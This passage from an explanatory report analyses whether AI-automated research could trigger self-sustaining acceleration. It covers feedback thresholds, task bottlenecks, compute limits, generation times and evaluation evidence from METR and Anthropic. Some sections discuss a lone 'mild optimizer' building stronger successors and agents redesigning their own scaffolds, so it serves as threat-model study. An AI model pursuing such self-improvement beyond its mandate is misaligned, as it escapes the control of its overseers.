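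The calculation is therefore better as a guide to what AI companies should measure than as proof that the feedback is weak. The most useful measurements would be the recent growth in algorithmic efficiency, the growth of each research input, and the extra research a company gets when it moves its staff from one model to the next. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

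### A critical value with no fixed level of competence

The math supports part of the critical-threshold picture. Growth behaves differently when feedback strength is above one than when it is below one, and this threshold is exact even if the inputs change gradually. But, as in Burtsev's model, feedback strength is a property of the whole research system, and the threshold isn't tied to any particular level of AI ability.

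One reason is that s depends on how much the next improvement would add to research output, not on how much AI has already added. For example, two laboratories might both have a return to research of 1. In the first, AI has already quadrupled research output, but another ECI point would add only 5%. In the second, AI has hardly helped yet, but another point would add 20%. The second laboratory is above the critical value and the first is below it, even though the first laboratory's AI is much better at research.

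The same model could also sustain the feedback in one field of research but not in another. If each ECI point adds 9% to research effort, the feedback strength is below one in a field where the return to research is 1 and above one in a field where it is 2. A company could therefore reach self-sustaining feedback without changing its models, by finding a field with more easy discoveries left.

Forethought's analysis separates competence from feedback even more clearly. In its simple model, every AI researcher can do all the work from the start. Whether progress then slows down or accelerates depends on how many papers the next doubling takes, which is a property of the subject they are studying.

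The commercial loops, in which income from AI pays for more computing power and data, can also move the threshold. In the extended model of Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration sustains itself when the contributions of the research loop and the commercial loops add up to more than one. If the research loop contributed 0.6 and two commercial loops contributed 0.3 and 0.2, the total would be 1.1, although none of the three could sustain an acceleration alone. This acceleration relies on growing hardware, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would still be below the threshold in this example.

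The loop doesn't need broadly capable AI either. Cunningham and colleagues consider systems that become very good at improving algorithms but remain ordinary at most other work. Such systems could keep algorithmic efficiency accelerating, and a test of general ability might miss the change that mattered for AI research.

Feedback below the critical value can still amplify an improvement. With a feedback strength of 0.56, an initial improvement and all those that follow from it total about 2.3 times the initial one. A research organisation could therefore produce several generations of stronger systems, with a mild optimizer contributing to each, without its progress becoming self-sustaining.

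## Partial automation, bottlenecks and the last human tasks

Tasks that only people can do may hold up the rest of AI research. A laboratory whose models write code in minutes still has to wait for its staff if only they can tell which experiments are worth running. If such tasks are a tight enough bottleneck, AI could add little until it learns the last of them, and research would then speed up sharply. Full automation would be a threshold much like the one in the critical-threshold picture. How likely this is depends on how well an abundance of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another.

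### A model with separate tasks

Jones's law can't settle this, because it treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

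Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. Tadepalli calls this share "capability", but it means the same as research automation. "Efficiency" is the research output that AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Multiplying efficiency by the available computing power gives X, the AI labour measured in human researchers. L is the number of actual human researchers. If a new AI system writes better code than the last one at the same cost, Tadepalli counts that as a gain in efficiency, because AI could already write code.

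The research tasks complement each other, so extra output on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another. The substitution parameter σ measures how well output on one task can replace output on another. At σ = 0, extra output on other tasks doesn't help, and research moves at the pace of its slowest task. At σ = 1 or above, enough AI labour could make up for any shortage of human work. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, a value from Epoch AI's economic model of automation. Nobody has estimated σ for AI research itself.

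If a laboratory assigns its people and computing power in the most productive way, its research output is:

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ = 0.61 and human labour set to 1, this becomes:

R = [α^1.64 × X^(−0.64) + (1 − α)^1.64]^(−1.56)

Suppose AI labour is ten times human labour and AI can do half the tasks. Then 0.5^1.64 is about 0.32 and 10^(−0.64) is about 0.23, so the bracket is about 0.39. Research output is then about 4.3 times what the people would produce alone.

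The formula holds until the automated share reaches X/(L + X), which is 91% in this example. Automation beyond that point only spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. People go back to helping with the automated tasks, and output stays at L + X, or 11.

### How output rises as AI takes over tasks

The table shows research output as a multiple of what people would produce alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | AI labour 1,000 times human labour |
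|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 75% | 9.0 | 31 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 207 |
| 99% | 11 | 959 |
| 100% | 11 | 1,001 |

At 50% automation, a hundred times as much AI labour barely helps, because people are the bottleneck. Even unlimited AI labour would raise output only 5.9-fold. At 90% the limit is about 370-fold, because the same people now concentrate on a tenth of the tasks. The curve therefore gets much steeper near full automation when AI labour is abundant. But going from 99% to 100% adds only about 4% in the second column and nothing in the first.

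A leap at the end would require far more AI labour or tasks that complement each other more tightly. With a million times as much AI labour as human labour, automating 99% of tasks multiplies output by about 92,000, and automating the last 1% multiplies it by another 11. With σ = 0 and 1,000 times as much AI labour as human labour, automating 50%, 90% and 99% of tasks multiplies output by only 2, 10 and 100, so the last 1% brings a tenfold gain. With σ = 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range, the same shares multiply output by about 20, 530 and 980, so more than half of the gain comes by 90%. The shape of the curve depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured in AI research.

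Progress speeds up less than research output grows. If each doubling of research output makes progress 1.52 times as fast, as in the earlier example of Jones's law, multiplying output by 5.8, 207 or 959 makes progress about 3, 24 or 62 times as fast.

Without human labour (L = 0), the formula gives zero output until AI can do 100% of the tasks, however much AI labour there is. Output then jumps at full automation, as in the earlier case of a model that had to learn all ten kinds of work. The formula probably exaggerates this jump, because it assumes that AI either can or can't do a task, while a real system might do the last few badly and still get a result. It also treats every task as essential, though a crude method of building a successor could skip many of them.

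### Two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration

Tadepalli then lets research output feed back into better AI, with computing power and human staff fixed. Better technology raises efficiency and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Let η be the percentage gain in efficiency, and μ the percentage fall in the human-only share, when the technology improves by 1%. With λ/β as the return to research from Jones's law, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these are true:

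efficiency return = (λ/β) × η > 1

capability return = (λ/β) × μ/(1 − σ) > 1

The capability return measures how quickly the limit set by human tasks rises. At σ = 0.61, each 1% fall in the human-only share raises that limit by about 2.6%, so μ is divided by 1 − σ.

If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, AI does its own tasks with fewer resources while the human tasks take up a growing share of the time, which economists call a Baumol effect. If capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not, the same AI labour has to cover more tasks, and total output can never exceed L + X. Efficiency gains act like population growth among AI researchers. Without them, the number of researchers stays the same while ideas become harder to find.

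In this model, the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Progress can still accelerate without end if the two conditions hold, so self-sustaining acceleration doesn't require AI to automate every task.

### Estimates of the two returns

Both returns can be written as ratios of growth rates. For efficiency, Tadepalli combined four estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper at a fixed level of performance and got about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency return is the ratio of the logarithms of these two rates, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

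Capability was harder to measure because nobody outside the companies has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumed that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. From the lengths of METR's tasks, Tadepalli estimated that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

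At that rate, the human-only share would fall from 50% to 10% in about eight months and from 10% to 1% in another eleven. If AI labour stayed at 1,000 times human labour, output would rise about 36-fold in the first period and less than fivefold in the second. Even the steep part of the curve would then take several months.

More computing power accounts for part of the growth in horizons, so only about 46% of that growth counts towards a software-driven acceleration. The capability return is then about 3.45. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible range of each input to see how much the results could vary.

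| | Point estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust result. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

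The efficiency return is very close to one, so small choices determine whether it is above or below one. One of the four estimates, a gain of about 9% a year, is far below the others, and leaving it out raises the return to about 1.26. Counting the computing power used for experiments as a research input lowers the return to about 0.8.

The capability return looks safer, but it depends on METR's tasks being a fair sample of research work. Only 15 of the tasks with measured human times take more than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours. METR's tasks also have a clearly defined scope and can be scored automatically, unlike much research. If the longest and vaguest research tasks make up more of the work than these data suggest, the human-only share will shrink more slowly.

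Tadepalli's model also leaves out AI that becomes better than the best people at choosing research directions, except as a gain in efficiency on that task. Because people always keep some tasks in the model, it can't describe what would happen after full automation. Its largest omission is the computing power for experiments, since X covers only the computing power that runs the AI researchers.

### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

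If thinking and computing power complement each other, a company with unlimited AI researchers but no new chips could speed up software progress only so far. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates what this limit would be if AI research behaved like other parts of the economy. An estimate of how well labour replaces capital in US manufacturing implies a maximum of about six times today's pace. Estimates from across the economy imply a maximum between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

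Forethought doubts that these figures apply. The studies behind them typically looked at changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, while automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measured the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Automated researchers with plenty of time to think could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.

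Forethought therefore thinks the maximum is most likely above 30 times today's pace, which would leave the early stages of an acceleration largely unaffected. It gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. Forethought bases these numbers, and its view that a maximum below ten times today's pace is implausible, on judgement and conversations with AI researchers.

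Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how well computing power and researchers' thinking substitute for each other in AI companies. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering various years between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so companies should have shifted strongly towards it if the two are good substitutes. The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly companies respond to such a change in relative prices. If it is above one, thinking can largely replace computing power, and if it is below one, a lack of computing power eventually holds research back.

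Their first estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, well above one. Their second allowed for the possibility that experiments may have to be close in size to the largest models to be useful. The largest models have grown so fast that such experiments have become more expensive, even though each calculation costs less. This second estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

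The data are too weak to show which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power at most companies, so they set it at a third of training computing power for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The second estimate also controls for training computing power, so one of its explanatory variables is part of the quantity it is meant to explain. This may partly account for a result near zero. The first estimate fell from above one to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently.

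There is also a historical argument against the second estimate. According to Forethought, the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen significantly over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI computing power. If these experiments were a tight bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it does not appear to have. However, the growth in training runs may have kept the measured rate of progress high.

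### Algorithms that need scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which inventions had made language model training more efficient. An earlier statistical study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from small models and found that most saved less than half of the computing power. The improvements also overlapped, so together they gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

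The researchers then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold across the range they tested. If that trend continued up to the computing power of leading models in 2023, an early transformer would have a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data added another 3.7-fold. Together these two changes make up 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. The changes that worked equally well at all scales together gave only a 2.6-fold gain.

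Much of the apparently steady flow of new ideas may therefore have been a few old ideas becoming more useful as companies used more computing power. The measured rate of progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. A series of ever larger modern transformers seems to gain about 63% in efficiency every year when compared with the LSTM, but gains nothing after an initial doubling when compared with a plain transformer.

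If so, estimates of the return to research wrongly include gains that came from bigger training runs, and progress would be slower with a fixed stock of chips. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a forum discussion of the paper, concludes that an explosion driven by software alone is unlikely, or would at least be quite slow.

That may go too far. The transformer was itself a research result, and it would have helped even if training runs had never grown. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the paper to separate the two effects between 2017 and 2025. As computing power grew, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. At a fixed 10^18 calculations per training run, it would still have doubled about every 13 months, though almost all of that gain came from the transformer. In Tadepalli's calculation, a doubling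 every 13 months would give an efficiency return of about 0.7. The very low estimate of 9% a year, from the same research by Gundlach and colleagues, excludes the transformer and would give only 0.1.

The evidence for scale dependence also has gaps. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10^18 calculations, and fewer than 10^17 for the LSTMs, so applying the results to leading models means extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared changes in model design with changes in data and found that, on what they call a naive reading, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data. AI researchers might be able to keep improving data without larger training runs. But Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped small training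 runs and hurt very large ones, so gains from data can depend on scale too.

Scale dependence could even make an explosion more likely. Forethought suggests that each new scale may make new useful algorithms available, and leading companies now train models at scales where nobody has searched for them for long. If hardware stopped growing tomorrow, AI researchers could still search for algorithms that work at today's scale, and past gains at smaller scales are a poor guide to how many there are.

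A related dispute is whether researchers can recognise a good algorithm without a large test. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago's XLab reported that the largest advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate. A commenter on the forum version replied that the three largest advances on the team's list had all begun at tiny scale. Both could be true, since an idea can start small while its value becomes clear only in a large run. In that case, a shortage of computing power would slow researchers more in choosing between ideas than in inventing them.

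Data could also be a bottleneck if AI needs to see millions of worked examples of every job before it can do them all. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concluded that a shortage of data would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

For a mild optimizer working alone, how much computing power it can get may matter more than any of these rates. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain from better algorithms is about 20-fold for models trained with 10^16 calculations, compared with thousands-fold at the scale of leading models. A system with a small computing budget would therefore benefit much less from published advances in training than a large company does. These figures apply only to training a model from scratch, not to reworking a strong existing one.

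## Why crossing a feedback threshold need not look like a jump

Research with a feedback strength just above the critical value of one can look almost the same at first as research just below it. Suppose a first improvement in AI adds 10 points on some scale, and each later round of research adds k times the previous round's gain. With k = 0.95, the second gain is 9.5 points and the third is about 9. With k = 1.05, those gains are 10.5 and about 11. The table shows the running totals.

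| Rounds completed | k = 0.95 | k = 1 | k = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.5 | 30 | 31.5 |
| 10 | 80 | 100 | 126 |
| 30 | 157 | 300 | 664 |
| 100 | 199 | 1,000 | 26,000 |

The total in the first column never reaches 200, while the total in the last column grows without limit. But after three rounds they differ by only 3 points, which could easily be measurement error. If each round takes six months, recording ten rounds would take five years.

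The crossing may be even harder to see because k would probably change gradually. Suppose k starts at 0.95 and rises by 0.01 each round as AI takes on more of the work. The gain per round falls from 10 points to about 8.6, levels off as k passes 1, and returns to about 9.9 when k reaches 1.05. In this example, progress is slowest around the point where it becomes self-sustaining.

Values this close to one are not far-fetched. For example, Tadepalli's estimate of the efficiency return was 1.07.

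### Gain, loss and hardening

Burtsev's model shows what goes into a number like k. It measures AI capability, x, by how far the cost of using AI to do a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard has fallen. For each task, it takes the natural logarithm of the factor by which the cost has fallen, and x is the average of these logarithms. It starts at zero and reaches 0.69 when costs have halved.

The speed of progress is the product of three factors. The first is baseline research productivity, which depends on money, staff and computers. The second shrinks as the easier discoveries run out. The third is the help researchers get from AI, which depends on how capable AI was some time ago, because researchers can't use an improvement until it is in a finished model.

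Suppose x rises by 0.01. The recursive gain, a, measures how strongly research productivity would respond if laboratories could use the whole improvement. With a = 3, research would become 3% more productive. Some of that benefit is lost in the development pipeline, for example when reviewers reject the AI's work or an experiment has to wait for a free computer. Burtsev calls the fraction that survives "operational closure", χ. With χ = 0.5, research becomes only 1.5% more productive.

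The same rise in x also makes the next improvement harder to find. Burtsev calls this the hardening of the research frontier, σ. With σ = 2, it lowers research productivity by 2%. The reproduction number compares the two effects:

R = χa/σ = (0.5 × 3)/2 = 0.75

Since R is below one, the effects of an extra improvement fade. If the laboratory then found better ways to check and use the AI's work, χ might rise to 0.8 and R to 1.2, taking the laboratory across the threshold without a better model.

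### Why money and delay affect only the pace

The research budget does not appear in the formula for R. A laboratory that doubles its baseline productivity makes improvements twice as fast, so AI's help with research grows twice as fast. But the laboratory also uses up the easy discoveries twice as fast, so the ratio R stays the same.

Money can still move the threshold indirectly. If new computers clear a queue of waiting experiments, more of the AI's work survives and χ rises. But Burtsev argues that spending alone is a poor guide to feedback strength. In one of the paper's illustrative scenarios, three research groups share their advances freely and put in 20% less effort than the reference case. In another, rival blocs put in 20% more effort but share less. The rivals reach human-level AI slightly sooner, after 9.0 years instead of 9.8, but then take 4.4 years to reach superhuman AI,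 versus 2.8 for the groups that share.

A bigger budget makes a crossing noticeable sooner. Suppose R is 1.2, an improvement takes six months to lead to better research, and a lucky discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of its expected path. With σ = 2 and Burtsev's baseline pace, the lead grows by about 1.6% a year, which nobody would detect. If a bigger budget made progress ten times as fast, the lead would grow by about 12% a year, and at a hundred times the pace it would grow by about 34%.

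No budget could push that figure above 44%. Each trip around the loop multiplies the lead by at most 1.2 and takes at least six months, so the lead can grow by a factor of at most 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 in a year. In general, the growth rate can't exceed ln R divided by the delay. Cutting the delay to three months would allow four trips a year, and the lead could then roughly double.

### Crossing the threshold and falling back

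In Burtsev's scenarios, x = 1 is the limit of what current research methods can achieve. Hardening is 2/(1 − x), so it starts at 2 and grows without bound as x approaches 1. Operational closure starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1 as AI improves. R can therefore rise at first, as laboratories get better at using AI, and fall later, when discoveries become too hard to find.

With a = 3, R starts at 0.75, passes one when x is about 0.11, peaks at about 1.06 and drops below one again when x is about 0.30. Progress is self-amplifying between those two crossings, but its speed rises by no more than about 2%, so the capability curve would look close to a straight line.

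AI's help is still very important in this scenario. Burtsev places human-level AI at x = 0.5, which would take 12 years to reach at the starting pace. In the scenario, it takes 12.9 years. Without feedback, the growing difficulty of research would have stretched this to 24 years, so the feedback mostly cancels the growing difficulty instead of producing visible acceleration.

A fall below one may not be permanent, since a new type of model or training method could extend the limit and start another episode of acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an acceleration that sustains itself now may not always do so.

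The table compares five scenarios that differ only in the recursive gain. The second mark, superhuman AI, is at x = 0.8.

| Scenario | Recursive gain | Highest R | Years to human-level AI | Years to superhuman AI | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 53 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
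| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

The gap shrinks from 72 years to less than six months, but not because anything special happens at R = 1. With a recursive gain of 2.8, R would peak at 0.99, just below the threshold, but progress at every level of capability on the way to human-level AI would be less than 10% slower than with a gain of 3. The two fastest scenarios include no crossing because they start above the threshold, with R at 1.5 in one and 3.75 in the other.

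In the fastest scenario, the gap of 0.45 years is also shorter than the half-year delay in the loop, so AI reaches the superhuman mark before any human-level system has had time to contribute to research. All the help comes from earlier systems below human level. A rule that applied only once AI reached human level would therefore come too late to affect when it reached the superhuman mark.

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody has measured the recursive gain, the operational closure or the hardening, and Burtsev chose values that would produce clearly different outcomes. The 24-year baseline comes from surveys in which experts put human-level AI at around 2050. Those experts may well have expected AI to help with research, in which case their date already includes some feedback. The 72-year gap depends heavily on where Burtsev put the marks. Without feedback,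 reaching level x takes 24x/(1 − x) years, so moving the second mark from 0.8 to 0.6 would cut the gap from 72 years to 12.

A shortage of hardware could also hide strong feedback. For example, if superhuman AI needs a hundred times as much computing power as human-level AI, and the world has twice the computing power it needs when it reaches human-level AI, the supply must still grow fiftyfold. If it grows by about a quarter each year, this takes about 16 years. That is longer than the 11.8-year gap in the weak scenario, so the speed of building hardware would determine the visible pace.

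### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter rounds

Burtsev's scenarios keep the delay fixed. Ord asks what happens when it changes, and calls it the generation time.

Equations such as Jones's law treat feedback as continuous, so every tiny improvement immediately helps produce the next one. If the feedback is strong enough, these equations give infinite capability at a finite date. Real feedback comes in rounds, and Ord shows that this makes infinite growth much harder.

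Suppose capability starts at 2, and each six-month round adds the square of the current level. After one round it is 2 + 4 = 6, after two it is 42, after three it is 1,806, and after four it is over three million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the level is finite at every date, because only finitely many rounds fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. The continuous version of this rule reaches infinity after three months, halfway through the first round.

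To reach infinity by a finite date, the process has to fit infinitely many rounds in before it. Ord illustrates this with an example published by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take over the work of making computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of speed takes 2 years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year and the one after that 0.5 years. The total is:

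2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

The tenth doubling would take less than a day and a half, and the infinite series of doublings would finish by the end of the fourth year.

It isn't enough for the rounds to keep getting shorter. If they took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, ten rounds would take 2.9 years, a hundred would take 5.2 and a thousand would take 7.5. That total has no upper limit, so any given date would still come after only finitely many rounds. Ord's theorem states the general rule. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when two things are true:

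- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up to an infinite total.

Neither condition can make up for the other. Even enormous gains don't help if rounds stay too long, while small and even shrinking gains are enough if rounds shorten fast enough. Shrinking doubling times don't guarantee short rounds either. A six-month round that multiplies capability by 16 contains four doublings, averaging six weeks each, but nobody can use the improvements until the round ends.

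A minimum generation time would therefore prevent infinite growth, but growth could still be very fast. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no round can take less than three months. The first four doublings happen as before and take 3.75 years. After that, speed doubles every three months, a sixteenfold increase each year. At four years, when speed becomes infinite in the original example, the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start.

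### The limits on shorter rounds

Training a leading model took about three months in March 2025, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Training could become shorter. If a new method makes training twice as efficient, developers can train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time.

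Forethought's median estimate is that, once AI does all the research, software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining raises this to six doublings, because developers have to use one to shorten training. Acceleration then takes about 20% longer. In a very aggressive case, where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of efficiency, retraining slows the acceleration by half.

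The delay is also longer if full automation arrives suddenly, before developers have shortened their training runs. In a simple model of this case, software would reach infinite efficiency after about 5 months if no retraining were needed, 10 months if training initially lasted 30 days, and 16 months if it initially lasted 100 days. The model comes from what Forethought calls a rough research note, and it assumes that developers can keep spreading training over more chips. If they can't, the slowdown could be much greater, and Ord expects training times to stop falling at some point.

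Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. This trend reflects what companies found worthwhile, not how fast they could train a model if they had to. Epoch AI also estimated that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. If algorithms improved much faster, long runs would become less attractive.

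The final training run is also only part of a round. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe it as the last step of a long process, after companies have run experiments at several scales, generated artificial training data and trained models that they never release. Halving the length of the final run would not halve the generation time unless these earlier steps became faster too.

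More computers don't necessarily speed up the experiments. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that parts of an experiment have to wait for the results of earlier parts. Extra computers let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten each one.

Better tools can increase the number of AI researchers that a laboratory can usefully run at once, for example by helping many agents divide up a project. If the tools improve as quickly as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual equations still apply. If they improve somewhat more slowly, an explosion can still happen but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once, to a new steady level. Trammell notes that researchers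 have barely studied which case is realistic.

Some loops are much shorter than a training run. Ord's example is an agent that can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives its model tools and instructions, in seconds. But the agent would probably run out of improvements quickly if the model stayed the same. At the other extreme, developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades.

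The time between releases is a poor measure of any of these loops. Sina's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026) cites a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which found that the average interval between new American and Chinese models had fallen to 44 days by September 2026, a third of what it had been. A company that starts a six-month project every 44 days releases a model every 44 days, but each improvement still takes at least six months to get through the process.

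Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Progress would be exponential while people do the research, then accelerate as automation shortens each round of research. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress would settle into a faster exponential, and later it would level off as AI approaches some limit. The middle phases could still be dangerous. If research ran at ten times its human pace, a decade of progress would take a year, even if the shape of the curve never changed.

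### What a capability curve can reveal

A rising growth rate does not show that a process will reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose a measure of AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30%, and so on. After a year it would be about 310 times its starting value, but it would stay finite at every later date. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can settle the question, because growth could always speed up or slow down later. A feedback strength above one is only limited evidence for an explosion.

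How the curve looks also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating for chess players. But every 400-point gain multiplies a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds.

Some scales can even reach infinity without a dramatic change in the system being measured. A system that completes 90% of its tasks fails once in ten tasks on average. At 99% it fails once in a hundred, and at 100% the number of tasks between failures is infinite. Ord warns that METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. It could rise without limit as a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked other skills that AI research requires.

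A real change of pace may also be unrelated to AI's help in research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a comment thread still active in late 2026, raises the possibility that Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025 because of large-scale reasoning training, which had already sped up OpenAI's progress in 2024.

Burtsev therefore recommends directly measuring the parts of the loop, including how much a better model raises research productivity, how much of that benefit reaches the next model, and how long this takes. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for reinforcement learning.

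## What tests and training records show so far

AI companies and outside evaluators have begun to measure parts of this loop. They test models on research tasks, ask staff how much AI helps them, and track how fast new models improve. The results provide the most evidence about research automation and the pace of AI progress, and the least about what one system could build alone.

### Research decisions and a training race

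Anthropic said in June 2026 that its staff were still better than Claude at choosing problems and deciding which results to trust. But it also reported that, in a test of individual research decisions, Claude's decisions beat those made by humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

In chess, a player who scores 64% against an opponent has a lead of about 100 Elo points, a clear but modest advantage. Passing 50% has no special effect, since a model that wins 49% of comparisons is about as useful to a research team as one that wins 51%. Results from two dates are too few to show whether the rise was steady or came with a single model.

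A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losing decisions were. A team can discard a model's worst ideas and use the rest, but when a model works alone, a single bad decision can ruin the project. The test is therefore good evidence that Claude contributes more to research than it used to, but weak evidence about how close it is to a competence threshold.

The NanoGPT speedrun is closer to the work of building a successor. In this public contest, people and AI agents compete to train a small language model in the shortest time. The model has 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2, and is trained on eight H100 chips. An April 2026 analysis in METR's *Notes*, a series of rough research updates, classifies the contributions of people and agents.

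Records always advance in steps, but some steps are larger than others. The third record brought a breakthrough, the Muon optimizer, a new rule for adjusting a model's weights during training. Other deep ideas appeared much later, such as Paired Head Attention at record 58.

METR's analysis lists several problems with using the speedrun as evidence about AI research. Models may have seen useful ideas in public code or papers, so it is hard to tell invention from recall. Only successes enter the record, so an agent with one good idea in a thousand attempts looks the same as one with a good idea in every two. What works for a tiny model may also not work for a leading one. The problem of recall matters less for a mild optimizer, because a successor built from published tricks can be just as dangerous as one built from new ideas.

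Failed attempts matter because they cost money. In July 2026 Tom Cunningham, also writing for METR, surveyed ways to compare agents with people at different levels of spending. An expenditure horizon reduces such a comparison to one number, the budget at which the person catches up with the agent. For example, an agent with $100 might improve a training method more than an engineer could for the same money, but the engineer might do better when both have $10,000, because by then the agent is repeating itself.

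This measure fits the competence threshold well because defining the threshold requires specifying a budget. If the horizon rose from $1,000 to $2,000 to $4,000 over successive models, the ability would be growing gradually. A sudden jump would look like one model that stopped making progress at $4,000, followed by one that never stopped.

Automatically scored contests can also overstate how useful an agent is. In March 2026, METR looked at code that recent agents had written and that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it.

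### How much AI speeds up researchers

Many estimates of uplift, including the fourfold figure in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, come from researchers' own reports. In one of Anthropic's surveys, the heaviest users of Claude reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, which suggests that a few very high answers raised the mean.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that relied on a survey of this kind. The reviewers concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and they criticized its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Coarse questions can make gradual progress look like a sharp threshold. If a survey asks only whether a model could replace a researcher, the answers may change from no to yes within a few months even though models have steadily become more useful for years. METR also thought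 the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, yet afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still overestimate how much the tools help.

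Records of actual work avoid this bias but have others. METR's Amy Deng investigated whether 5,305 transcripts from METR staff's use of Claude Code could provide an upper limit on the time saved. Such data can't easily provide more than an upper limit, because people give agents the tasks that agents do well, including some they would otherwise have skipped.

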